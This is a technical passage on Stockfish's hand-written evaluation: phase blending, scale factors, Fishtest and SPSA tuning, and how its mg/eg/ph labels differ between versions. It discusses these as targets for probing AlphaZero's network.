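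When no such special case applies, Stockfish 12 uses general rules, which Debian's copy of the source sets out. The "side ahead" is the side that the endgame total favours:

| Position | Scale factor |
|---|---|
| One bishop each, on squares of opposite colours, and otherwise only pawns | (18 + 4 × passed pawns of the side ahead) / 64 |
| The same bishops, but with other pieces on the board | (22 + 3 × all pieces and pawns of the side ahead) / 64 |
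| One rook each, the side ahead has at most one extra pawn and all its pawns on one wing, and the other king stands next to a pawn of its own | 36 / 64 |
| Only one queen on the board | (37 + 3 × knights and bishops of the side without the queen) / 64 |
| Anything else | (36 + 7 × pawns of the side ahead) / 64, but at most 1 |

Bishops on opposite colours can never attack or defend the same squares, so the weaker side can often block the pawns permanently. If the side ahead has two passed pawns in such an ending, the scale factor is 26/64, or about 0.41. The rule in the last row applies to far more positions. It sets the scale factor to 1 if the side ahead has at least four pawns, 0.89 if it has three, and 0.56 if it has none.

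The king-safety example from the previous section shows both adjustments at work. White had a queen and knight against a queen and rook, with three pawns each, and the danger count cost Black 410 units in the middlegame and 81 in the endgame. The four pieces are worth 7,133 units, so φ is 0.28, and s is 0.89 because both sides have three pawns. The penalty in the final score is

0.28 × 410 + 0.72 × 0.89 × 81 ≈ 167

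That is about 0.8 of a pawn, compared with two pawns before blending. The code treats the position mostly as an endgame because so few pieces are left, although the two attacking pieces are enough to give mate.

### A worked printout from Stockfish 6

Stockfish blends only the totals, so its printout doesn't contain a blended value for mobility or any other single term. Ferdy, in *SF6 eval command output*, ran into this problem on a programmers' forum in 2015. He was writing a program to annotate games and wanted it to comment on White's superior mobility whenever the term reached half a pawn. In his test position it was White's move, and White had a pawn more but a bishop less. Stockfish 6 printed these values, in pawns:

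| | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White's mobility | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Black's mobility | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| Mobility, White minus Black | −0.13 | +0.31 |
| Total of all terms | −3.21 | −2.76 |

The final evaluation, shown below the table, was −3.09. The middlegame mobility values favour Black and the endgame values favour White, so the side favoured by the blended term depends on the game phase.

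De Groot replied that the printout included neither the phase nor the scale factor, and suggested changing the code to print them. Ferdy didn't want to modify the engine, so de Groot and another user proposed working backwards from the totals. If the scale factor is 1, the phase must satisfy −3.21φ − 2.76(1 − φ) = −3.09, which gives φ = 0.33/0.45 = 0.73. Mobility would then be

0.73 × (−0.13) + 0.27 × 0.31 ≈ −0.01

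Because the printed numbers are rounded to the nearest hundredth, the exact result could even be slightly positive.

But the pieces on the board don't fit a phase of 0.73. Only three minor pieces are missing (a bishop, a knight and one more of either), so Fruit's count gives 21/24, or 0.875. Stockfish 12's limits and piece values would give 0.91. At 0.875 the two totals blend to −3.15, which is 0.06 lower than the final evaluation in the printout. The difference is probably the small bonus for the side to move, which Stockfish 12 adds after blending. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20171217-0811* (2017) shows that the static evaluation already included such a bonus in 2017. If Stockfish 6 did the same, whoever did the calculation in the thread mistook the bonus for an effect of the phase.

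With the phase at 0.875, mobility is about −0.08, so Black has the better mobility. It would favour White only if the phase were below 0.70, which is unlikely with so many pieces on the board.

A small bonus has such a large effect here because the totals are only 0.45 apart, so an error of 0.06 in the final score shifts the phase by about 0.14. If the totals were 0.10 apart, the same error would shift it by 0.6. Stockfish 12 makes the method even less reliable by rounding the blended score to a multiple of 16 units, or 0.08 of a pawn. Researchers should compute the phase from the pieces instead, using the limits and piece values of the version that produced the labels.

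In Stockfish 12's printout, the endgame figure in the Total row already includes the scale factor, but the figures for mobility, threats and the other individual terms do not. Someone who multiplies every row by the scale factor will apply it twice to the total.

### The suffixes mg, eg and ph

McGrath and colleagues named each of their Stockfish 8 labels after the term, the side and the stage of the game. For example, `threats_w_mg` is the middlegame value of White's threats. The letters w and b stand for White and Black, and t, for total, stands for the difference between their values. Since AlphaZero's input shows every position from the point of view of the player to move, they relabelled White and Black as "mine" and "opponent".

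Each label's name ends in `mg` for the middlegame value, `eg` for the endgame value, or `ph` for the "phased" value. The study defines `ph` as a sum of the other two, weighted by the phase of the position. The researchers focused on labels ending in `t_ph`, such as `total_t_ph` and `threats_t_ph`, because they considered these the highest-level versions and the ones Stockfish uses in its evaluation.

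Stockfish never computes `threats_t_ph` separately, but the label is still the number of units that threats contribute to the score, provided that the researcher also applies the scale factor to the endgame value. Blending is a weighted sum, so blending each term and then adding the results gives the same total as adding the terms and then blending, apart from rounding.

The number of labels suggests that the researchers calculated the ph values themselves. The Stockfish 6 printout has 13 rows. Nine give values for White, Black and the difference, and the other four (Material, Imbalance, Pawns and Total) give only the difference, which makes 9 × 3 + 4 = 31 entries. With three stage values per entry, there would be 93 labels, exactly the number in the study. A printout with this layout contains only the 62 middlegame and endgame values. Of the 31 ph values, only the one for the total has a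 counterpart in the printout, the final evaluation.

The study's definition of ph mentions the phase but not the scale factor, so the labels for single terms probably omit the scale factor. The total could be an exception, because Stockfish's printed final evaluation includes it.

Anyone with the study's label values could check whether a scale factor was applied by comparing `imbalance_t_mg` with `imbalance_t_ph`. In the 2019 source file, Costalba and colleagues give Imbalance the same value for the middlegame and the endgame, and Ferdy's printout shows −0.63 for both. The two columns would therefore match in every position if no scale factor was applied. A scale factor would bring `imbalance_t_ph` closer to zero in endings with bishops on opposite colours.

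### The same activity with different labels

The phase depends on the whole board, so an exchange on one side of the board changes the label for a piece on the other. In Stockfish 12, a rook with ten available squares earns 41 units in the middlegame and 158 in the endgame. If the rook keeps its ten squares while other pieces come off, its blended value rises:

| Pieces left on each side, besides the king and pawns | Phase | Blended value of the rook's mobility |
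|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 41 |
| All but the queen | 0.66 | 80 |
| One rook, two bishops, two knights | 0.45 | 106 |
| One rook, one bishop | 0.02 | 155 |
| One rook | 0.00 | 158 |

The rook is equally active throughout, but the last label is almost four times the first. The whole change is an error if the label is supposed to measure how active the rook is. It may be right if the label measures how much that activity is worth, since players generally agree that an active rook matters more in an endgame.

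Programmers also decide which terms change with the phase. Chessprogramming wiki's *CPW-Engine eval* describes a small teaching engine that counts each available square for a rook as 2 points in the middlegame and 4 in the endgame, but values a knight's squares equally in both. It adds its penalty for attacks on the king after blending, at full strength, if the attacker has a queen and at least two attacking pieces. In the mating position above, exchanging Black's rook for White's knight would have further reduced the weight of Stockfish's middlegame penalty, but the change in phase would not have affected the teaching engine's king-attack penalty.

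Applying the scale factor to a single term makes its label depend on the rest of the board in another way. Suppose White has two pawns, Black has five, the phase is 0 and White's mobility advantage is 64 units. Under the last rule in the table of scale factors, the mobility label is 50 if the endgame total slightly favours White and 64 if it slightly favours Black. A tiny change in pawn structure could therefore change the mobility label by 14 units. The total score doesn't jump, because the endgame total is close to zero when its sign changes. Leaving out the scale factor avoids this problem, but the label no longer measures what mobility contributes to the score.

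### Phase as a shared factor

All ph labels for a position use the same phase. When the players trade queens, mobility, king safety and threats all move towards their endgame values, even if the middlegame and endgame values of each term stay the same. A probe can use information about the remaining pieces to predict all these labels better, so good results on several terms are not fully independent evidence that the network represents several concepts.

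Information about the remaining pieces is easy to find. McGrath and colleagues could predict each side's material, counted with fixed piece values, at every layer of AlphaZero and even from the input. But blending multiplies the phase by the middlegame and endgame values, so a linear probe has the same difficulty as with the king-safety danger count. Unless the network has already combined activity with the phase, the probe can only give each a fixed weight and add them.

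In Stockfish 12's rook mobility table, a rook with two available squares is worth 2 units in the middlegame and 23 in the endgame, while one with ten is worth 41 and 158. The eight extra squares add 39 units when the phase is 1 and 135 when it is 0, but a sum of separate mobility and phase terms has to give them the same value in both cases. If all four combinations of mobility and phase are equally common, the best such sum is wrong by 24 units in each.

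### Choosing a label

A middlegame label is the value Stockfish would give a feature if the position counted entirely as a middlegame. The code computes this value in every position, including rook endings where its weight is zero, and it computes endgame values in the opening, where they have no effect on the score. A probe trained on all positions with one of these labels must therefore predict many numbers that never influenced the engine's choice of move. But these labels don't change merely because pieces have been exchanged elsewhere, so they are the better choice for testing whether a network represents piece activity.

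The ph label is better for testing whether the network represents how much a feature matters now. Learning this could help AlphaZero with its task of predicting the game's result, since an active rook may affect the result more once other pieces have gone. Comparing all three labels can also help with the ambiguity that McGrath and colleagues noted for threats. If a probe predicts `mobility_t_mg` and `mobility_t_eg` well but `mobility_t_ph` poorly, the network probably represents the activity without Stockfish's weighting.

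## How the weights were tuned: evidence from engine matches

Stockfish's developers chose most of the constants in the hand-written evaluation by playing the engine against slightly altered copies of itself. They kept a change if the altered copy won more games, or if the change simplified the code without weakening the engine. None of these tests compared a mobility score with a player's judgement of mobility.

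### Fishtest

A developer who wants to change the evaluation, for instance by raising the penalty for an isolated pawn, submits the altered code to Fishtest. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes a program, installed by volunteers, that downloads a book of openings and both versions of the engine, plays a batch of games between the two versions and uploads the results. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 16, Fishtest has a capacity of tens of thousands of processor cores.

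The games are fast. In the short test described in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes goes on to a long test, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The maintainers then review it and may still reject it. The guide discourages patches that add ten lines or more, so a crude formula for king safety has an advantage over a longer one that follows the concept more closely.

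Speed also affects whether a change passes. According to the guide, a change that only makes the engine 1% faster has an 85% chance of passing. A term that describes a concept better but takes longer to compute must therefore improve play enough to make up for the engine searching fewer positions.

### The sequential test

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the change: that it is worth E₀ Elo, or that it is worth E₁. As results come in, the server updates the log-likelihood ratio

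LLR = ln [P(results if the change is worth E₁) / P(results if it is worth E₀)]

and stops when the ratio reaches a limit. The code in Debian's *SPRT.cpp* sets the lower limit at ln(β/(1 − α)) and the upper one at ln((1 − β)/α). Here α is the accepted risk of passing a change worth only E₀, and β is the risk of failing one worth E₁. If both are 5%, the limits are ±ln 19, or ±2.94, the figures that appear in Stockfish's test records.

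As a simplified example, suppose no game ends in a draw and the bounds are 0 and 5 Elo. A player who is 5 Elo stronger wins 50.72% of games. Each win for the altered version adds ln(0.5072/0.5), about 0.0143, and each loss subtracts about 0.0145. With 5,150 wins and 4,850 losses, the ratio is about 3.3, so the change passes. In practice, many games are drawn. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a model that scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. This takes fewer games than counting wins, draws and losses separately.

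The bounds have become narrower as the engine has improved. The 2016 figures below come from developers' notes on accepted changes, and the current ones from Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*:

| Test | Typical bounds in 2016 | Current bounds |
|---|---|---|
| New code or new values, short games | 0 and 5 | 0 and 2 |
| New code or new values, long games | 0 and 5 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
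| Simplification, short or long games | −3 and 1 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

The current bounds are in normalized Elo, a unit that makes a test's expected length independent of how many games are drawn. In one test reported by FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949*, a loss of 1.50 ordinary Elo equaled 2.95 normalized Elo, so the bounds can be even narrower in ordinary Elo.

One accepted evaluation patch dates from May 2016, six months before Stockfish 8. Nicolet (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160528-1257*, added a bonus for a pin or a possible discovered attack on the opponent's queen. Stockfish 12's Queens row consists of the same idea, written as a penalty for the queen's owner. The results were:

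| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32,020 | 5,914 | 5,652 | 20,454 |
| Long | 10,946 | 1,530 | 1,375 | 8,041 |

In the short test, the new version won 262 more games than it lost, a margin of one win per 122 games played, which corresponds to roughly 3 Elo. That justified keeping the bonus, but it is very indirect evidence of how much a pinned queen matters in any particular position.

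The procedure also leaves room for judgement and error. Savard (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160408-1822*, proposed a king-safety penalty for undefended squares near the king. It failed the short test after 112,499 games but passed the long one after 36,805, and went into the engine. In January 2020 the developers removed several accepted patches after a test showed a loss of strength, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) records their decision to tighten the bounds.

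### Tuning many weights at once

Testing every constant separately would take too long, so developers often tune them together with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. The following example uses two weights, a bonus of 70 for a hanging piece and one of 56 for a knight outpost:

1. For each weight, the program chooses plus or minus at random and makes two versions of the engine. With a step of 4, one version might have 74 and 52, and the other 66 and 60.
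2. The two versions play a pair of games.
3. The program moves each weight towards the version that did better, by c × r × (wins − losses), where c is the step and r is a learning rate. If the first version wins one game and draws the other, and r is 0.05, the move is 4 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.2. The weights become 70.2 and 55.8.
4. The program chooses new signs and repeats the process.

Both c and r change over the run. After k pairs of games, Stockfish's contributor guide gives them as

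c = c₀/(1 + k)^γ and r = a₀/((A + 1 + k)^δ c²)

where c₀, a₀, A, γ and δ are settings for the run. With suitable settings, the weights move a lot at first and then settle.

One pair of games cannot show whether the hanging-piece bonus or the outpost bonus made the difference, so both weights move. Over many pairs the signs vary independently, so a weight that affects results should drift in a consistent direction while the accidental moves largely cancel. According to the guide, tuning many values at once still produces random change, and values the engine rarely uses may hardly move. A constant can therefore differ from its neighbours in the same table because of chance in the tuning games.

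These runs can be very large. candirufish (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180714-0613*, changed various king and pawn values after 2 million tuning games, then confirmed the new set in an ordinary long test of 32,783 games. Because that test covered the set as a whole, it would not have exposed one poor value among several good ones.

Some earlier programmers instead tuned evaluations to prefer the moves experts played. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* calls this move adaptation, and Thomas Nitsche described it for chess in 1982. Weights tuned this way would reflect human judgement more directly, though still only judgement about which move to play.

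### Simplification patches

Developers also try to remove code. A simplification doesn't have to gain Elo, but it has to pass tests designed to catch a loss. With the current bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, a removal that loses 0.75 normalized Elo has about an even chance of passing each test, because the loss falls at the midpoint. A new term that gains 0.75 would probably fail the short test, where the midpoint of the bounds is 1. A concept with a small but real effect on results may never enter the evaluation, or may disappear from it later.

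The bonus for a king that attacks enemy pieces shows how tuning and simplification interact. In 2018 Stockfish had one value for a single attack and another for several. According to 31m059 (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180705-2334*, a tuning run had given the second "a strange negative value", and the engine rarely used it. A king attacking two pieces could therefore lower its own side's threats score. The developer removed the value for several attacks and raised the other to compensate. In the long test the simplified version won 18,329 games and lost 18,350, which was enough to pass.

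A term can also become removable because a new one overlaps with it. King safety once included credit for squares that the defender's king and bishop both protected. In September 2019 the developer 31m059 tried to increase this credit, but every attempt did badly in the short test. Another developer then introduced a broader count of defended squares on the king's side of the board, which covered much of the bishop's contribution to defence. 31m059 (2019) reports in *Dev Builds » 20191123-2334* that the bishop credit could then be removed without a significant loss, in tests of 22,209 short and 152,107 long games.

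A patch that passes a simplification test can also correct an obvious mistake. Until April 2020, the king-safety code gave a better score to a king with no pawns than to one whose pawns were far away. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200418-1329* (2020) notes that this might have encouraged Stockfish to throw pawns away to make its king "safer". The correction was accepted as a simplification, which didn't require evidence that the mistake had been losing games.

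### Weight can move between terms

Fishtest measures only how the total evaluation score affects match results. If two terms usually rise and fall together, developers can shift weight from one to the other and the engine will play almost the same moves.

The Threats row, for example, mixes attacks on hanging pieces with squares where the opponent's pieces cannot move freely, and the number of such squares is likely to be correlated with mobility. Let h be White's lead in hanging pieces attacked, r its lead in restricted squares and m its lead in mobility squares. Here are two invented weightings:

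- Weighting A: Threats = 70h + 8r and Mobility = 4m
- Weighting B: Threats = 70h + 2r and Mobility = 10m

In these four positions r and m are nearly equal:

| h | r | m | Threats, A | Threats, B | Mobility, A | Mobility, B | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | −8 | −7 | 6 | 54 | −28 | −70 | −22 | −16 |
| −1 | 6 | 7 | −22 | −58 | 28 | 70 | 6 | 12 |
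| 0 | −9 | −10 | −72 | −18 | −40 | −100 | −112 | −118 |

The totals under the two weightings differ by at most 6 units, about 0.03 of a pawn. Both weightings rank the positions in the same order, so an engine would choose the same position under either.

The mobility labels are two and a half times as large under B, but this doesn't affect r², because a linear probe can scale its weights to match. The threats labels rank the positions differently. The first position scores highest under A, although no piece is hanging there, and the second scores highest under B. If a layer contained exactly the threats label from A and nothing else, the best linear prediction of the label from B would reach an r² of only 0.24 on these positions. Shifting weight between ingredients does the most harm to labels that combine several of them, as most rows of Stockfish's evaluation do.

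Developers have made such shifts deliberately. Nicolet (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160513-1101*, simplified the penalty for doubled pawns and compensated in the piece-square tables. The penalty is part of the Pawns row and the piece-square values are part of Material, so the change affected both labels, although it was meant to leave playing strength unchanged.

Stockfish's developers have also used one constant to cover several ideas. In *Dev Builds » 20160506-1804*, Savard (2016) added an "unsafe checks" penalty to king safety that was also meant to cover some pins and discovered checks. In *Dev Builds » 20180730-0626*, Nicolet (2018) added a measure of attacks near the king to the danger count. Because the code squares that count, he expected the new measure to have its main effect through its correlation with the checks and pins already counted. This overlap between terms made the engine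 stronger, though it would be wasteful in a set of measurements.

FauziAkram (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20170219-2200*, reduced the middlegame value of queen and rook mobility to discourage bringing these pieces out early, which lets the opponent develop while attacking them. An early queen move may make the queen just as mobile as before the patch, but it now adds less to the label.

Weight can move only so far unnoticed. During a search, the engine evaluates huge numbers of positions, including many that no sensible player would reach. If two terms differ often enough in those positions, shifting weight between them will change the engine's moves and eventually its results.

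### What quiescence search takes care of

The tests also measure the evaluation together with the search that uses it. When a line of the main search reaches its planned depth, the quiescence search begins. If the side to move is not in check, the program computes the static evaluation and treats it as a score that side can get without capturing, which assumes that at least one quiet move keeps the score. The program then tries captures, scores the resulting positions in the same way, and keeps the best result for the side to move.

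Take again the white bishop that attacks Black's undefended queen, a threat worth about 150 units in the middlegame. If material is level and nothing else favours either side, the two possible turns lead to very different results:

| Side to move | Static evaluation for White | After quiescence search |
|---|---|---|
| White | About +150 | More than +2,500, because White takes the queen |
| Black | About +150 | About +150, because Black can probably move the queen |

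The capture replaces the static score when White is to move, so the size of the threat bonus hardly matters there, but the bonus remains in the result when Black is to move. The matches therefore tuned the bonus largely on positions where the opponent could still respond, and less than a pawn is a plausible value for such a threat. Raising it to the value of a queen would make the label more accurate when White is to move but would ruin the engine's evaluations when Black is.

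Stockfish also uses static scores from unsettled positions to help direct its search. Softpedia's release notes from July 2016 include a rule that uses the static evaluation to decide whether to try a null move, a shortcut in which the program lets one side pass to see whether a line is worth searching further. A bad score there can waste time or cut off a good line, so the matches test these scores to some extent too. But for this purpose, the score doesn't have to be right about the capture itself.

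Errors that captures cannot correct do more harm. In a blocked position from 2018, White's pawns had closed the king's side completely, yet Stockfish still counted an attack there in White's favour. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180228-1203* (2018) gives the static evaluation as +4.5 pawns in a game White could not win, and no exchange was about to correct the error. A patch that reduced the king-safety penalty in such positions passed a short test of 16,467 games with bounds of 0 and 5, so this kind of error had been losing Stockfish points.

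### Quiet and unquiet positions as labels

Stockfish's evaluation code assumes that the king is not in check. In Debian's copy of Stockfish 12, the main function of the hand-written evaluation begins with an assertion that no piece is giving check, which stops a debugging build of the program if it is false. The search handles positions with a king in check by trying the legal ways out.

The trace function prints no scores for a position in check. Release builds usually leave assertions out, however, so a researcher who calls the evaluation directly on such a position may get normal-looking numbers that can be badly misleading. For example, a side in check may have only two legal moves, while its mobility score still counts squares that its pieces attack all over the board.

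If researchers take a position from every move of a game, their dataset will include checks, half-finished exchanges and pieces about to be captured, like the queens in McGrath and colleagues' most extreme cases.

One remedy is to remove positions in check and keep only those where the quiescence search returns the static evaluation unchanged. This filter suits labels for material, mobility and the total score, but it is less suitable for threat labels because it removes many positions where the side to move can carry out a threat. A probe could then do well on the remaining positions without showing that the network recognises an immediate threat.

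Alternatively, researchers can use the final position of the quiescence search both to compute the label and as the network's input. This keeps the label and activations matched, though that position may never have occurred in a game. The simplest check is to report r² separately for quiet and unquiet positions. The two results may be similar for pawn structure, since a hanging queen doesn't change the number of isolated pawns, but they could differ greatly for the total score.

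### Match results and winning chances

One argument for these labels is that match-tested weights carry real information about winning chances. Stockfish chooses moves by comparing scores, so an evaluation that ranked quiet positions almost at random would lose games. When Geschwentner (2015) tuned all the king-safety terms together, the new values gained 9.2 ± 3.1 Elo over 19,514 short games. This gain would be hard to explain if the king-safety score had little to do with the danger to a king. Chess masters who label positions by hand usually have no comparable test of whether their ratings help win games.

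The developers have also checked whether some gains appear only against a near-identical opponent. After replacing an asymmetric king-safety calculation with a simpler one, they played 40,000 long games against an older release. Next Chess Move's *Symmetric King Safety* reports a lead of 54.7 Elo, with no sign that the new version had become worse against weaker engines.

This reply is strongest for the total score in quiet positions. AlphaZero's value output also learned from game results, so there is good reason to expect some agreement between the two. The reply is weaker for a single row, because several ways of dividing the total could give the same playing strength, and weakest for a constant that the engine seldom uses.

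The best weights also depend on how much time the engine has per move. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181227-2038* (2018) discusses a patch that made Stockfish compute king safety in every position. The patch's developer suggested that the lost speed cancelled out the benefit at short time controls, but that the benefit remained at long ones. In FauziAkram's 2026 test, values that had passed at very long time controls measured 1.5 Elo worse at the short one. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish, so its network could still have benefited from learning information that Stockfish's developers found too slow to compute.

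## How the labels differ between Stockfish versions

Each accepted patch can change how Stockfish calculates a term such as "king safety", so a label depends on the version of the code that produced it. Comparing two versions of the evaluation file gives an idea of how much the labels differ. The first is Debian's copy of Stockfish 12, from 2020. The second comes from Stockfish's 2022 source code and has no release number. It probably dates from around Stockfish 15, released in April 2022, because it still uses a definition of the centipawn that the developers replaced in version 15.1.

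Between the two versions, the developers gave some features new weights, changed what some terms measure without renaming them, and added or removed a few rules.

### New weights for the same features

Most of the constants changed by a few percent, and some stayed the same:

| Constant | Stockfish 12 | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| King attack weights for knight, bishop, rook and queen | 81, 52, 44, 10 | 76, 46, 45, 14 |
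| One safe queen check | 772 | 730 |
| Knight with eight available squares | (33, 25) | (37, 26) |
| Rook with ten available squares | (41, 158) | (41, 153) |
| Passed pawn on the second rank | (9, 28) | (2, 38) |
| Knight or bishop attack on a rook | (89, 119) | (103, 130) |
| Hanging piece | (69, 36) | (72, 40) |
| Rook shut in beside its king | (55, 13) | (55, 13) |
| Material needed for the Space row | 12,222 | 11,551 |

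The earlier king-safety example, in which White's queen and knight attack Black's castled king, shows what such changes do to a label. With the same pawn shelter score of 160 in both versions, the results are:

| | Stockfish 12 | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| Safe queen check on h7 | 772 | 730 |
| Queen and knight attack the ring | 182 | 180 |
| One weak square | 185 | 183 |
| Everything else | 158 | 158 |
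| **Danger** | **1,297** | **1,251** |
| Penalty | (410, 81) | (382, 78) |
| Black's king safety, middlegame | −338 | −310 |

The label changes by 28 units, or about 8%, and nearly all of the difference comes from the lower value of the safe check.

Both versions count the same squares for mobility and differ only in their tables. If all nine possible counts for a knight are equally common, a linear prediction of the 2022 middlegame values from those of Stockfish 12 has an r² of 0.998, so this change would make almost no difference to a probe.

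Constants that decide whether the code computes a term at all can have a larger effect. Suppose each side has its king, queen, two rooks, one bishop and all eight pawns, no pawn is blocked, and White has eight safe squares in the centre, none of which counts twice. With Stockfish 12's piece values, the two sides' pieces other than pawns are worth 11,830 units in total. This is below Stockfish 12's limit for the Space row but above the 2022 code's limit, so White's space is 0 in Stockfish 12 and 8 × 10²/16 = 50 in the 2022 code. A comment in both files gives the exchange of six knights and bishops as an example of when the term switches off, but in the 2022 code that exchange alone no longer switches it off.

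Between Stockfish 12 and the 2022 code, one limit for skipping terms in lopsided positions rose and the other fell. In a printout, the lead at which the code skips mobility, king safety and the piece rows rose from 1,400 + m/64 to about 1,816 + m/64, where m is again the value of all pieces other than pawns. The later limit, which applies only to threats and space, fell from 1,300 + m/64 to 1,042 + m/64. If White leads by 1,250 units when the code checks this later limit and m is 6,400, Stockfish 12 computes the threats and the 2022 code leaves them at zero. During a game, the 2022 limits also rise with the size of the search's best score, so a label taken from inside a search can differ from the printed one.

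### New definitions under old names

The passed-pawn rules changed in a way that matters more. Take the earlier example of a white passed pawn on e6, under the same conditions. Its middlegame value depends on what Black has in front of it:

| Black's defence | Stockfish 12 | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 558 | 559 |
| Attacks d7 only | 378 | 487 |
| Attacks d8 only | 378 | 331 |
| Undefended knight on e8, no attacks on the squares ahead | 558 | 211 |
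| Attacks e7 | 138 | 127 |

Stockfish 12 checks only which squares Black attacks. A knight on e8 attacks none of the squares ahead of the pawn on the d-, e- or f-file, so the old code treats the pawn as free to advance even with the knight on its promotion square. The 2022 code also counts squares that Black's pieces occupy. This lowers the pawn's middlegame value by 347 units and its endgame value by 329, both more than a pawn and a half. The new label is closer to how a player would judge the position.

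The 2022 code also adds a fairly high bonus when White's pawns attack every unsafe square ahead. The e6 pawn attacks d7 but not d8, so two positions that had the same label in Stockfish 12 now get 487 and 331.

If a layer contained exactly the Stockfish 12 values, a linear probe could reach an r² of at most 0.29 on the 2022 values in these five cases. The cases were chosen to show the differences, and agreement would probably be much better over a random sample of positions. But a new definition can change how a label ranks positions, and a linear probe cannot correct that by rescaling.

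The versions also score some knights on outposts near the edge of the board differently. If such a knight attacks no enemy piece and there is at most one enemy piece on its half of the board, Stockfish 12 gives it (−7, 36). The 2022 code gives it (0, 10) for every pawn of either colour on that half, so its endgame value is 20 with two pawns there and 60 with six. The Knights row therefore now depends partly on the number of pawns.

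Earlier versions also differed in how they counted mobility. When Stockfish 12 counts the squares a bishop or rook attacks, it includes squares behind a queen of either colour. In Softpedia's log of development versions, the patch that extended this treatment to the opponent's queen comes after an entry from December 2017. Stockfish 8 came out a year before that entry, so it probably leaves out the squares behind an enemy queen and gives a bishop facing one a lower mobility count.

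The king-safety formula has also changed. Chess Programming Wiki's *King Safety* reproduces a table based on an older Stockfish formula, converted to centipawns. The penalty grows slowly at first, then by about 12 centipawns per step, and stops at 500. Stockfish 12 has no cap. A danger count of 3,000, which several safe rook and queen checks can produce, gives a penalty of 2,197 units in the middlegame, or more than ten pawns. Because r² uses squared errors, a few positions with such extreme values could noticeably change a probe's r² under the newer formula.

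### Added and removed rules

Stockfish 12 gives a rook (6, 11) for standing on the same file as a queen of either colour. The 2022 code drops this bonus and subtracts (10, 5) if the rook shares a file with a blocked pawn of its own side. Suppose White has a rook on d1 and a pawn on d4, and Black has a pawn on d5 and a queen on d8. These rules contribute (6, 11) to White's Rooks row in Stockfish 12 and (−10, −5) in the 2022 code, although the row has the same name and most of its other rules are unchanged.

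A later version can also add a whole row. Stockfish 12 prints an adjustment called Winnable, which is not in the list that McGrath and colleagues took from Stockfish 8. That list contains the total and twelve other entries, from material to space. Part of the Winnable adjustment is older, and developers called it initiative. Next Chess Move's *Adjust initiative in pure pawn endgames* records a patch that increased initiative when only kings and pawns remain, because a small advantage is often enough to win such endings. The patch passed tests of 48,770 short and 22,252 long games. According to its description, the calculation had changed several times recently, and the coefficients could perhaps be tuned again.

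By 2022 the developers had also redefined one of its inputs, outflanking. Stockfish 12 subtracts the kings' distance in ranks, whichever king is further up the board. The 2022 code instead adds the white king's rank and subtracts the black king's, so outflanking is higher when the kings have passed each other. With White's king on e6 and Black's on c3, outflanking contributes −9 in Stockfish 12 and +45 in the 2022 code.

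Other changes affect the total but not the rows for individual concepts. The 2022 code no longer adds a bonus for the side to move. It also lowers the scale factor, usually by 8/64, when all the pawns are on one side of the board. In the king-safety example, this lowers it from 0.89 to 0.77. This change and the new weights together reduce the penalty in the blended score from 167 units to about 150, if the game phase is the same in both versions.

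### The break at version 12

In version 12 (2020), the developers made NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) the main evaluation. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the network takes less than a microsecond to evaluate a position on an ordinary processor, so the engine can still search a very large number of positions.

Stockfish 12 kept the hand-written evaluation for positions where one side is far ahead, and later versions changed the rule for choosing between the two. When the last move was a capture or a pawn move, the limits are:

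| | Stockfish 12 | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in material and piece-square values above which the hand-written evaluation runs | 550 | 1,712 + m/32 |
| Hand-written score below which the engine uses NNUE after all | 150 | 297 |

When White leads by 1,000 units, or about five pawns, Stockfish 12 uses the hand-written evaluation if the result is large enough, while the 2022 code uses NNUE. A dataset of "Final evaluation" lines from both versions would therefore mix two kinds of evaluation under one name. Even within a single version, the kind would vary by position.

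Both versions also reduce this final score as moves pass without a capture or pawn move, but at different rates. After 50 such half-moves, Stockfish 12 multiplies the score by 0.50 and the 2022 code multiplies it by 0.69. The label therefore changes if the position file leaves out the move counter.

Stockfish 16, released at the end of June 2023, was the last release to contain the hand-written evaluation. The developers deleted it in July, before releasing Stockfish 16.1 in February 2024. Researchers who want a score for mobility or king safety now have to run an older version or copy its code into a separate program.

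### A new meaning for the centipawn

The unit of the displayed score has also changed. Stockfish 12 and the 2022 code divide the internal score by the endgame value of a pawn, so +1.00 means an advantage worth one pawn in an endgame. According to the FAQ, this scale no longer suited the engine, partly because NNUE's evaluation is much less closely tied to material. A score of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means both sides are equally likely to win, though the game will almost certainly be a draw.

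The conversion comes from a statistical model of games that Stockfish played against itself on Fishtest, at the time control of the long tests. Between human players, +1.00 may lead to a very different share of wins. The FAQ's curves are for Stockfish 15.1 (December 2022), and the developers expect them to change as the engine improves, so the new unit, too, depends on the version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pawn is worth 200 internal units and a score of 320 gives a 50% chance of winning. An internal score of 240 is then +1.20 on the old scale, which divides by 200, and +0.75 on the new one, which divides by 320. Dividing every score by the same number would not change a probe's r², but it would change an average error stated in centipawns. In recent versions, +1.00 is meant to indicate a 50% chance of winning regardless of the material, so the divisor has to vary with the pieces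 on the board. The displayed score is therefore not a fixed multiple of the internal one, and a probe can get a different r² for each.

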